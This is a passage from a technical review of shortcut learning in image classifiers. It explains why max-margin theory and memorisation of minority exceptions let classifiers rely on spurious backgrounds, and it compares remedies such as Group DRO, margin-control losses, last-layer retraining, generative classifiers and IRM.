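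We can therefore rank solutions by the sum of their squared weights, $\|w\|^2$, with smaller sums preferred. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, base their explanation of shortcuts on this result and cite similar proofs for the optimisers Adam and RMSProp.

By this measure the two-weight classifier should ignore the background. Majority images require $w_c + Bw_b \ge 1$, and minority images require $w_c - Bw_b \ge 1$. Any nonzero background weight makes one of these conditions harder to meet, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c = 1$ and $w_b = 0$. A single cow on sand and a single camel on grass are enough to impose the second condition, so the proportions of the groups make no difference. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as an apparent paradox, because the four kinds of image seem to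 capture everything that matters about cows and camels, yet the largest-margin solution ignores the background, which real classifiers use.

### The cost of memorising an exception

Puli and colleagues add the missing details in the form of random noise. Each of their artificial images is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,].$$

The first two numbers are the background and the core feature of the two-weight classifier, where $z$ equals the label with probability $\rho$ and its opposite otherwise. The remaining $d-2$ numbers, $\delta$, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They are unrelated to the label, but no two images have the same values.

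A classifier that uses only the object needs a weight of 1 on the second number, at a cost of 1. The alternative starts with a weight of $1/B$ on the background. This gives majority images a margin of 1 and minority images a margin of $-1$, so each of the $k$ minority images still needs another 2. The classifier can get this from the noise by adding up the noise of all the minority images, each multiplied by its label, and using a multiple of the sum as weights:

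$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{minority}} y_i\,\delta_i.$$

For a minority image, this sum contains the image's own noise. Multiplied by itself, that noise gives about $d$ squares that average 1, which raises the margin by about $\gamma d$. The noise of the other images is unrelated, so its positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a disturbance of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. Majority images are not in the sum, so their margins change only by a disturbance of that size. The benefit to the minority therefore grows in proportion to $d$, while the harm to the majority grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

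With 10,000 noise values per image and 100 exceptions, $d$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{kd}$ is 1,000. Setting $\gamma$ to $2/10{,}000$ raises the margins of the minority images by about 2 and shifts those of the majority images by about 0.2 in either direction. Ignoring these disturbances, the total cost is

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d},$$

or $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$ for $B = 10$. Making up for the disturbances takes somewhat larger weights, but the cost stays well below the 1 that the object alone requires.

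In this example the object is perfectly clear and no label is uncertain. A classifier needs a large weight to get a margin of 1 from the object only because the object's number is small compared with the background and with the combined length of the noise. If the object's number were $\pm 10$, using it alone would require a squared weight of just 0.01, and the shortcut would not reduce that.

The noise in a new picture of a cow on sand was not in the training images, so the noise weights raise or lower its score at random. The average margin of new minority images is $w_c - Bw_b$. If the background contributes more than the object, this average is negative and the classifier gets more than half of these images wrong.

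### A theorem and an experiment that it does not cover

Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen in the largest-margin solution. For their artificial data there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the background contributes more than the object ($Bw_b > w_c$) whenever

$$n > N_0, \qquad k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\,k\ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

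The first two conditions require many images and few exceptions. The third provides enough noise values to fit the exceptions without changing the predictions for the majority. The fourth makes the background strong enough that using it adds little to the weight norm needed for memorising. To prove the result, Puli and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the weight norm of any solution in which the object contributes at least as much as the background. They then show that a solution using the background and noise can fit the training images with a smaller norm.

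The required number of noise values depends mainly on the number of exceptions, since the number of images enters only through a logarithm. A linear classifier can therefore prefer the shortcut even if it has fewer weights than there are training images. This matters because earlier explanations had blamed an excess of weights. But the proof sets $C_1$ at more than five million, so a collection with just one exception would need over 100 million images before the theorem applied to a classifier with fewer weights than images. Much smaller numbers would probably do, but the theorem shows only that the effect is possible in such classifiers.

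The accompanying experiment used 1,000 images of 300 numbers each, with $B = 10$. The background agreed with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but scored under 40% on the test images. It correctly classified about 90% of the test images in the majority group and about 30% of those in the minority group. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data.

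The largest-margin solution probably doesn't explain this result. With about 100 exceptions and 300 noise values per image, there are only three noise values for each exception. The squared weight norm is then $0.01 + 400/300 \approx 1.34$, higher than for the object alone. Fitting the exceptions would also shift the majority margins by about 1.2 in either direction, enough to make many of them negative. A mixture of object, background and noise could have a squared norm below 1. But even if the noise of different images did not interfere, the mixture with the smallest norm would take about 0.55 of a majority image's margin from the object and 0.36 from the background. The largest-margin solution for these data therefore probably favours the object, and the classifier was still far from it after 50,000 passes. The experiment would then be a case of slow training, as in statistical skew, with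 noise making the delay much longer.

Another experiment by Puli and colleagues fits the theory better. It used 800 numbers per image, for which the formula gives a value of 0.51, and penalised large weights. The best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger ones reduced it to below what it was with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that when weights have to be small, the background and noise lower the loss more than the object does.

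### Larger collections need larger weights

Real objects are harder to recognise in some images than in others, unlike a single number that always equals the label. A cow may stand at an odd angle or behind a fence. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how large the weights must be to fit different numbers of handwritten digits. They converted each digit into a long list of random features, so that a linear classifier could separate the classes, and computed the smallest weights that gave every training image a margin of at least 1. These weights grew with the number of images, and the same happened with CIFAR-10. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images.

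Because of this growth, a network needs only small weights to fit a small minority. Suppose that fitting all the images by the object requires weights with an overall size of at least 10, while fitting the minority alone requires a size of at least 2. Using the object for every image then gives a squared size of $10^2 = 100$. With a background feature of $\pm 1$, a background weight of 1 gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of $-1$. Adding twice the minority's object weights raises the minority's margin to 1. The total squared size is then $1 + (2 \times 2)^2 = 17$, provided the added weights do not push any majority image towards the wrong side.

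Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in the required weights a geometric skew. If $r$ is the size of the weights for the minority divided by the size of those for all the images, then in the simplified form of their theorem the background weight $w_b$ of the largest-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

| Ratio $r$ | Background weight at least | Background weight at most |
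|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.80 | no useful limit | 0.25 |
| 1 | no useful limit | 0 |

Reversing the background lowers a majority image's margin by $2w_b$, so an image with a margin of 1 gets the wrong label if $w_b$ is above 0.5. The lower limit guarantees this when $r$ is below $1/16$. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole collection, the upper limit rules out any use of the background. Between these extremes, the limits constrain $w_b$ only loosely, and Nagarajan and colleagues did not try to make them tight. The full theorem also includes small corrections, which matter if the background feature is very weak or the object is very easy to use.

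To test the idea, they added a binary background feature to the digits and trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They varied how often the feature agreed with the label in training, from half the images to all of them, and made it disagree in every test image. Test accuracy fell steadily as agreement in training increased.

Puli and colleagues object that a positive background weight need not do much harm, and give an example of a classifier that has one and still gets every minority test image right. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem also does not distinguish between weights that capture the shape of a digit and weights that memorise a single image, since both count as weights on the object. The theorem explains why the background gets some weight, but not why accuracy on the minority falls below chance.

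A classifier can also rely more on the background than on the object when the background leaves no exceptions to memorise, because the background consists of many pixels. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a core feature that always equals the label and many independent background features that each match the label a little more than half the time. Added together, the background features classify every training image correctly. If there are 2,500 of them and each is right 60% of the time, their combined weight in the largest-margin solution is at least five times that of the core feature. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so a real background of 2,500 pixels provides much less evidence than 2,500 independent features would.

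### Training with and without individual details

Bayat and colleagues compared otherwise similar artificial datasets with and without details unique to each image. The images consisted of a core feature, a stronger spurious feature and noise. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images.

Without the noise, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and classified the majority images correctly. It then had to give more weight to the core feature to fit the minority images, and it ended up classifying both groups of test images correctly. With the noise, it started the same way but used the noise to fit the minority images. Its training loss fell to zero, but it still misclassified minority images it had not seen.

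The difference comes from the gradient. Without noise, a misclassified picture of a cow on sand keeps producing a gradient that changes the weights until the core feature is strong enough to correct the error. When the images contain noise, the classifier becomes confident about that picture by memorising it, and the gradient shrinks. Memorising can therefore preserve a shortcut even when training would eventually favour another solution, because little gradient remains to change the classifier. This would account for the result of Puli and colleagues with 300 numbers per image.

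Bayat and colleagues compare such a classifier to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre and added extra circles to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. In both cases, the additions save an explanation that already works for most observations. The comparison is inexact because Ptolemy's circles could predict where a planet would be next year, whereas memorised noise doesn't help classify new pictures.

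They also state a theorem for linear classifiers with a weight penalty that shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows. Without noise, the classifier labels new images correctly. With noise, it labels every new image according to the spurious feature, under two conditions:

$$d \gg \ln n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma \gg \sigma\sqrt{d/m}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of noise values per image, $\sigma$ is their typical size, $\gamma$ is the strength of the spurious feature, and $m$ is the number of majority images. Memorising the whole majority would take weights with a squared norm of about $m/(\sigma^2 d)$, while using the spurious feature takes about $1/\gamma^2$. The second condition therefore requires that fitting the majority with the spurious feature take a much smaller squared norm than memorising it.

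The first condition seems too weak. It makes the noise of any two images nearly unrelated, but many small overlaps can add up to a large one. If 100,000 of a million images are exceptions and each image has 1,000 noise values, a linear classifier has far too few weights to fit the exceptions by their noise. It could then reach perfect training accuracy only by using the core feature. The result probably also needs a condition relating $d$ to the number of exceptions, like the one in the theorem of Puli and colleagues.

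### Larger models and the worst group

If memorising the exceptions lets a network keep relying on the shortcut, a model too small to memorise them should do better on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They changed the training loss so that every group had the same total weight, however few images it contained, which meant that a model that ignored the exceptions would have a high loss.

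For CelebA, they trained ResNet10 networks of different widths. For Waterbirds, they passed the pictures through a network already trained on other images, converted its output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

| Model | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, wide networks that fit all training images | 100% | under 40% |
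| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training images | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, but the large models did worst on the smallest groups, which were blond men and waterbirds on land. They had labelled all the training images in those groups correctly, but must have done so in ways that did not carry over to new images.

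Giving the minority more weight fails in large models because a fixed factor matters less as the margins grow. In Waterbirds, there are about 62 times as many landbirds on land as waterbirds on land. Multiplying the loss of a waterbird on land by 62 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln 62 \approx 4.1$, since $62e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 4.1)}$. That change is large when margins are around 2 but trivial when they are in the hundreds. For linear classifiers that can fit every image, the extra weight does not change the largest-margin solution.

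To find out which properties of the data cause the problem, Sagawa and colleagues created 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. The core numbers were so noisy that even the best possible classifier based on them would be right only about 84% of the time. A classifier that used the core feature would therefore have to memorise about 480 examples to fit all the data, compared with only 300 if it used the spurious feature.

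Large models again did worse on the minority, with a worst-group accuracy of about 45%, compared with 71.5% for the best small model. Larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with meaningless noise, or when both groups were the same size. They did worse only if the minority was small and the spurious feature was clear enough compared with the core feature.

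In their theorem, when there are enough noise values, the weight norm of a linear classifier based on the spurious feature grows with the number of minority images, while that of one based on the noisy core feature grows with the total number of images. If the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and several other conditions hold, the largest-margin classifier has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third. In a matching case without noise values, reweighting keeps worst-group accuracy above three quarters.

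The theorem does not cover a clear object. Puli and colleagues point out that in the theorem's setting, the spurious feature adds information about the label even when the core feature is known, so the best possible predictor on unweighted data would use it. The three accounts give different reasons why the object is hard for a classifier to use. For Sagawa and colleagues, the object is noisy, so the classifier has to memorise the images where it points to the wrong label. For Nagarajan and colleagues, it includes difficult cases that need larger weights, and for Puli and colleagues, it is clear but faint.

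These experiments date from 2020 and used networks that are small by present standards. They show that a larger network can do worse on minority images when trained with reweighting, but they don't establish that larger modern networks generally will.

### Enough weights for the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to models having more weights than they need to fit all the training images, but the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues failed with only 300 weights and 1,000 images. The two findings are consistent if a model needs only enough spare weights to memorise the exceptions. A linear classifier can typically fit random labels on about twice as many random images as it has weights. One with 300 weights can therefore fit about 600 images, which is fewer than the full 1,000 but many more than the roughly 100 exceptions.

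The Waterbirds result is consistent with this. The training set contains 240 exceptions, and the best model had 90 random features, enough to fit random labels on about 180 images. It misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group, so it had not simply memorised that group. This is only a rough check, because the images are not random points and the model also had to classify the majority.

Spare weights alone don't make a network memorise the exceptions. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, the largest models did better than all the small ones when the groups were balanced. In the data of Puli and colleagues, 300 weights may well be enough to fit the exceptions, but the largest-margin solution probably still favours the object because memorising the exceptions would require larger weights overall. A classifier needs considerably more noise values than exceptions before using the shortcut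 and memorising the exceptions clearly requires smaller weights than using the object.

A network can also fail on the exceptions without having spare weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained without reweighting had poor worst-group accuracy at every size. A small model that cannot memorise the exceptions can leave them misclassified, since they contribute little to the average loss. Memorisation therefore explains how a shortcut survives when a network fits all its training images, but it may not be needed to explain why a network fails when it never fits the exceptions.

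### Beyond linear classifiers

The theorems of Puli, Nagarajan, Bayat, Sagawa and their colleagues all concern linear classifiers. A deep network changes its features during training, so how easily it can classify a picture by its object or memorise the picture is not fixed in advance.

Deng, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove part of this account for a simple two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial image is made up of patches in any order. One patch contains the core feature, one contains the spurious feature and the rest contain noise. The network applies the same filters to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up.

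Because of the cube, each training step strengthens a filter's response to a feature in proportion to the square of its current response. A small lead therefore grows quickly. The spurious feature wins if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2\alpha - 1),$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features and $\alpha$ is the majority's share. For $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be only about 4% stronger. At the end of the period that the proof covers, the network has learned the spurious feature, its response to the core feature has hardly changed since the start, and it gets every minority image wrong.

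The proof by Deng and colleagues covers only this early stage, so it does not show whether the network later fits the exceptions by memorising their noise or by learning the core feature. The evidence for that later step in non-linear networks is experimental. Puli and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 of their artificial images, this time with 100 numbers each. After 40,000 passes, it had perfect training accuracy and a loss below $10^{-10}$, but its test accuracy was under 40%.

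Nagarajan and colleagues looked for geometric skew in ResNets. They added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 pictures, with the colour linked to the class only in training. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points on pictures without that link. They argue that ResNets, too, need larger weights to fit more of CIFAR-10. In another test, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. They attribute this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The result shows that a network can fail on an uncommon kind of picture even if the feature that makes the picture uncommon never predicted the label.

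Puli and colleagues also compared two ordinary training runs on CelebA. One used a larger step size and more weight decay, and its worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, about 20 points higher than in the other run. At its best point, after 13 passes, its average loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and the minority, so the margins were probably similar. In the other run, the minority had a higher loss than the majority even on the training images. This is consistent with the idea that shortcuts are associated with unequal margins, but step size and weight decay affect much else in training, so the comparison does not show that the margins caused the difference in accuracy.

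## What happens when the data, the loss or the assumption is changed

If a network relies on the background because too few training images show objects against unusual backgrounds, adding more of these images should help. If it relies on the background because it can memorise these exceptions, making them harder to memorise should help even when the images stay the same. Testing a remedy therefore also tests the explanation behind it. Some remedies need a group label for every training image, while others need none.

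### Balancing the groups

Developers who know the group of every training image can discard images until the groups are the same size. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so a balanced subset contains 224 of the 4,795 training images. The background then no longer predicts the label, and the first step of gradient descent gives it no weight. In CelebA, a balanced subset contains 5,548 of the 162,770 training images.

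Giving the minority images more weight keeps the whole dataset, but a large network can undo the effect by memorising those images. Puli and colleagues point out that discarding images, unlike reweighting, changes the largest-margin solution. When the groups are equal in size, a classifier needs weights of about the same size to follow the background as to follow its opposite, so neither has an advantage. But a smaller dataset is also easier to memorise, and the classifier may overfit all four groups.

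Shrinking a training set without balancing its groups lowers worst-group accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even for very small subsets, but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the training images contains only about six waterbirds on land.

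### Choosing images without group labels

Group labels are expensive, so several methods identify the likely exceptions without them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem about the start of training gives a reason to expect this to work, since the images a network gets wrong early on should mostly be exceptions. Their 2026 method likewise uses memorisation as a guide to removing bias from a dataset.

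Published results for JTT on Waterbirds vary widely. Bayat and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with JTT and 72.6% with ordinary training, a gain of 14 points. Puli and colleagues measured 71.7% and 70.8%, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports 32.9% and 32.2% for networks that all started from random weights, with no group labels available. The gain in each of these two comparisons was about one point. Starting from a network already trained on other images seems to matter much more than using JTT.

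Dharmasiri and colleagues examined a related practice, in which developers reduce a collection to a "coreset" of its most useful images. They tested five ways of scoring images and five rules for choosing among the scores, on ten image and text datasets with known spurious patterns. Three scores came from training a network on the full collection:

- how far its predicted probabilities were from the correct label
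- how uncertain its prediction was
- how often it learned the image and then got it wrong again

The other two used a pretrained network's internal features to measure how far an image was from the nearest cluster of images or from the centre of its class.

The researchers measured how well each score ranked the exceptions above the other images. They used average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of exceptions for a random one. On Waterbirds, the forgetting score reached 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. On a version of UrbanCars with misleading objects beside the cars, it reached 13.8%, compared with 5.0%. The distance from the class centre reached only 5.2% on that version of UrbanCars, so selecting images by distance would hardly change the share of exceptions.

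To measure the bias in a selected subset, they compared how often a spurious feature $a$ occurs with a class $y$ and how often it occurs overall:

$$\text{bias level} = \max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}.$$

The full Waterbirds training set has a bias level of about 3.7, because 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all the birds appear over water. A balanced set has a level of 1.

Keeping the hardest images sometimes lowered the bias level, as expected if many of them are exceptions to the spurious pattern. But a lower bias level did not reliably make the classifier more robust. One possible reason is that a coreset of hard images also includes images that are hard for other reasons, such as a wrong label or a blurred animal. The proportions of the groups matter, but so does whether the classifier can learn the object from the remaining images.

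### Adding edited images

A developer can also create exceptions to a spurious pattern. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a diffusion model edits a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the picture really shows the new class. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" only because the edit darkened a watermark, the teacher rejects the prediction, and the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label.

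Such pictures tend to fall into the minority groups, which makes the group sizes more equal. CFKD needs no group labels, and it can work even if the collection contains no exceptions. Its drawback is that a teacher has to judge the edited pictures. Delzer and Bender produced four for each of 1,000 images in most of their tests, and used a second network as the teacher instead of a person.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

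Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) leaves the images alone and replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \hat R_g(w).$$

In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. An optional term adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, because models usually generalise worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The method needs group labels for all training and validation images.

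If memorisation lets the shortcut persist, changing the loss should achieve little while the network can still memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA in 2019. With ordinary weight decay, worst-group accuracy was about 41% whether they minimised the average loss or the worst group's loss (Group DRO). With much stronger weight decay, it rose to about 87% under Group DRO but stayed below 40% under the average loss. Strong weight decay stopped the network from fitting every training image, and the choice of loss then determined which images it fitted.

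Bayat and colleagues report that Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%, about seven points below their figure for ordinary training. Some drop is expected if the average weights each group by its share of the training images, as Sagawa and colleagues did. Birds over their usual background then dominate the average, and a classifier that ignores the background lacks a useful clue for classifying them.

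### Penalising large margins

Puli and colleagues developed losses that need no group labels in training. Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as a margin grows, so the majority images can have much larger margins than the exceptions. The new losses, which they call margin control, have their minimum at a moderate margin. One of them, which Pezeshki and others had introduced earlier for a different reason, adds a penalty on the square of the margin $m$:

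$$\ell(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is smallest at a margin of about 1.18. A classifier that relies on the background raises the margins of cows on grass and lowers those of cows on sand, so it cannot keep both near 1.18 unless something else offsets the difference. Another version uses the gentler penalty $\lambda\ln(1+m^2)$. A third matches the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin, beyond which the loss rises, and a fourth reduces large margins before computing the loss.

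Puli and colleagues proved that, on their artificial images, a linear classifier with fewer weights than training images must rely on the object alone if every image has exactly the same margin. Equal margins impose one equation per image. Relying on the object alone satisfies all of these equations, and because the other details are random, there is no other solution. The theorem does not cover a large network, which has more weights than images and so could equalise the margins by memorising details.

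The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained with the new losses and with three older methods. Correct-n-Contrast, one of the methods, uses a first network to guess the groups, then trains a second one to represent images with the same label similarly across groups. The researchers chose settings and the stopping point using group labels on the validation images for the first two columns of results, and only class labels for the last two.

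| Method | CelebA, groups known in validation | Waterbirds, groups known in validation | CelebA, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 60.0% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
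| Reversed loss | 81.1% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| Damped margins | 79.4% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% |

All four losses gave better results than ordinary training in every column, with the same images and the same kind of network. This is good evidence that the problem arises partly because cross-entropy rewards ever larger margins. However, each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two for ordinary training on CelebA with known groups differed a lot (a standard deviation of 9.4 points). Accuracy on the worst groups also remains well below the average accuracy of ordinary networks, so unequal margins are probably not the whole cause.

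Margin control was also fast to train. A pass through CelebA took about 20 minutes, the same as ordinary training, compared with about 80 for Just Train Twice and about 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues use networks' errors on unseen images to guide the training of another network. They train two networks on separate halves of the training images, using a method that encourages both to rely on shortcuts. Each network then classifies the half it has not seen. It cannot have memorised those images, so it usually misclassifies the ones that are exceptions to the shortcut.

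The researchers correct these probabilities for the networks' typical confusions between classes and call the result $\bar p(y \mid x)$. While training the final network $f$, they add its logarithm to the network's scores, or logits, before computing the cross-entropy:

$$p_{\text{train}}(\cdot \mid x_i) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \ln \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

Suppose $\bar p$ gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on grass and 0.1 for a cow on sand. The shift adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds of "cow" on grass and subtracts the same amount on sand. Before the final network has learned anything, its loss is 0.105 nats on the cow on grass and 2.303 nats on the cow on sand. Because the shift already accounts for what the background can contribute, the network can reduce its loss mainly by learning something else. After training, developers drop the shift and use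 $f$ alone.

The method needs no group labels for the training images. Using group labels for model selection made little difference to its worst-group accuracy, which was 88.1% on Waterbirds with or without them, and 90.5% on CelebA with them and 89.9% without. On both datasets the method did slightly better than Group DRO, which had every group label, though on CelebA the difference is within the reported uncertainty.

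It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the logit shift. Bayat and colleagues also list results for Group DRO with groups inferred from the same kind of paired networks. This method scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA without any group labels. Most of the improvement may therefore come from finding the exceptions, however the training then emphasises them.

A fixed shift, like a fixed weight, has less effect as the margins grow, so stopping early probably contributes to the method's success. Bayat and colleagues choose the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, using inferred groups when the true ones are unavailable.

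They also measured whether the method reduced memorisation. Their score for an image is the probability of its correct label when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not:

$$p_{D}(y_i \mid x_i) - p_{D \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The memorisation scores are approximations, because retraining without each image in turn would take too long. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, the scores were higher for minority images than for majority ones. After memorisation-aware training, they were lower overall and similar in both groups. This is consistent with memorised exceptions helping a shortcut to survive, but the method also changes which features the network learns, so the result does not isolate memorisation as the cause.

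### Retraining only the last layer

A network that classifies images by their background may have failed to learn the object, or it may have learned the object but given it too little weight in the final layer. Developers can test which is true by retraining only the final layer on a balanced set of images. This method, deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the balanced set. Delzer and Bender report that in the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set gave results similar to those of Group DRO.

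A variant picks out exceptions automatically by giving more weight to images that the first network predicted poorly. In the comparison by Bayat and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 72.6% and 47.2%. These gains are strong evidence that the frozen layers already contained most of the information needed to recognise the object.

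They do not show that the network learned this information from the biased images. Researchers usually start Waterbirds networks from weights trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so the networks may already have had useful bird features before they saw those images.

Delzer and Bender avoided that problem by starting from random weights, but they had no spare images, so they retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training images, usually eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining changed little. For microscope images of ovarian follicles, they had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. After retraining, average accuracy over the groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Retraining can only help if the balanced images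 still produce a loss, which is why the method's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen.

### Modelling the image instead of the label

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given each label and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses diffusion models to classify images. During training, the model receives a noisy picture and its correct label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new picture, the program adds noise to it several times and has the model predict that noise under each possible label. It chooses the label that gives the smallest average error.

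The model cannot make this error small using the background alone, because it also has to account for the bird. Its loss therefore never flattens as a classifier's does once the classifier can predict the label from the background. The method needs no group labels or information about the spurious feature. The paper compares it with ResNets of three sizes, all trained from scratch and selected by accuracy on images from the same source as the training data.

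| Dataset | Ordinary, same source | Generative, same source | Ordinary, worst group or new source | Generative, worst group or new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples, new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years, worst region) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

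The generative classifier's gain is very large on Waterbirds but small on CelebA, where an ordinary network trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people reached 68.9%, almost the same result.

The paper found that, on a text dataset, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in an ordinary classifier but not in a generative one. Training a classifier to model the text as well as the label did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for the generative classifier. So, at least for text, learning to model the input is not enough, and the model has to do so separately for each label.

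Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the image results. The diffusion model had 395 million weights, while the smallest ResNet had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better, but even the largest was much smaller than the diffusion model.

Generative classifiers do not always do better. The paper compares two linear methods on artificial data with a core feature, a stronger spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and noise. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the core feature varied little within each class, linear discriminant analysis gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression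 on both the training source and the minority, because it gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within a class, even if that feature is not the object.

According to the paper, classifying images this way takes too much computation to be practical. A diffusion model has to process every image many times for each label, which would be especially slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

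### Several training distributions

The remedies so far treat the training images as one collection. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, divides them into environments, such as hospitals or camera locations, and drops the assumption that all images come from a single distribution. It looks for features $\Phi$ for which the same final classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment $e$:

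$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

This is hard to solve, so the practical version multiplies the network's score $f$ by a scale $s$ and penalises any environment in which a change of scale would lower the loss:

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(s f)}{\partial s}\Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

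In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of one half of the training images and 90% of the other. A rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is too confident in the first half and not confident enough in the second, so the derivatives are about $+0.087$ and $-0.087$. They cancel in the average loss, so ordinary training does not change the rule, but the penalty uses their squares, which do not cancel. A rule that follows the digit's shape with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both halves.

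The colour rule still has the lower loss, 0.423 nats compared with 0.562. The shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is larger than about 19. Arjovsky and colleagues used a large penalty and raised accuracy from about 17% to about 67% on the test images, where the colours are mostly reversed. A classifier that read every digit perfectly would score 75%.

IRM requires a record of which environment each image comes from, but not of what differs between the environments. It can't detect a spurious pattern that is equally strong in every environment. If colour agreed with the label for 85% of the images in both halves, IRM would not penalise the colour rule. IRM can also fail when the network memorises the training images, because a network that fits every image confidently has a loss and a derivative near zero in every environment.

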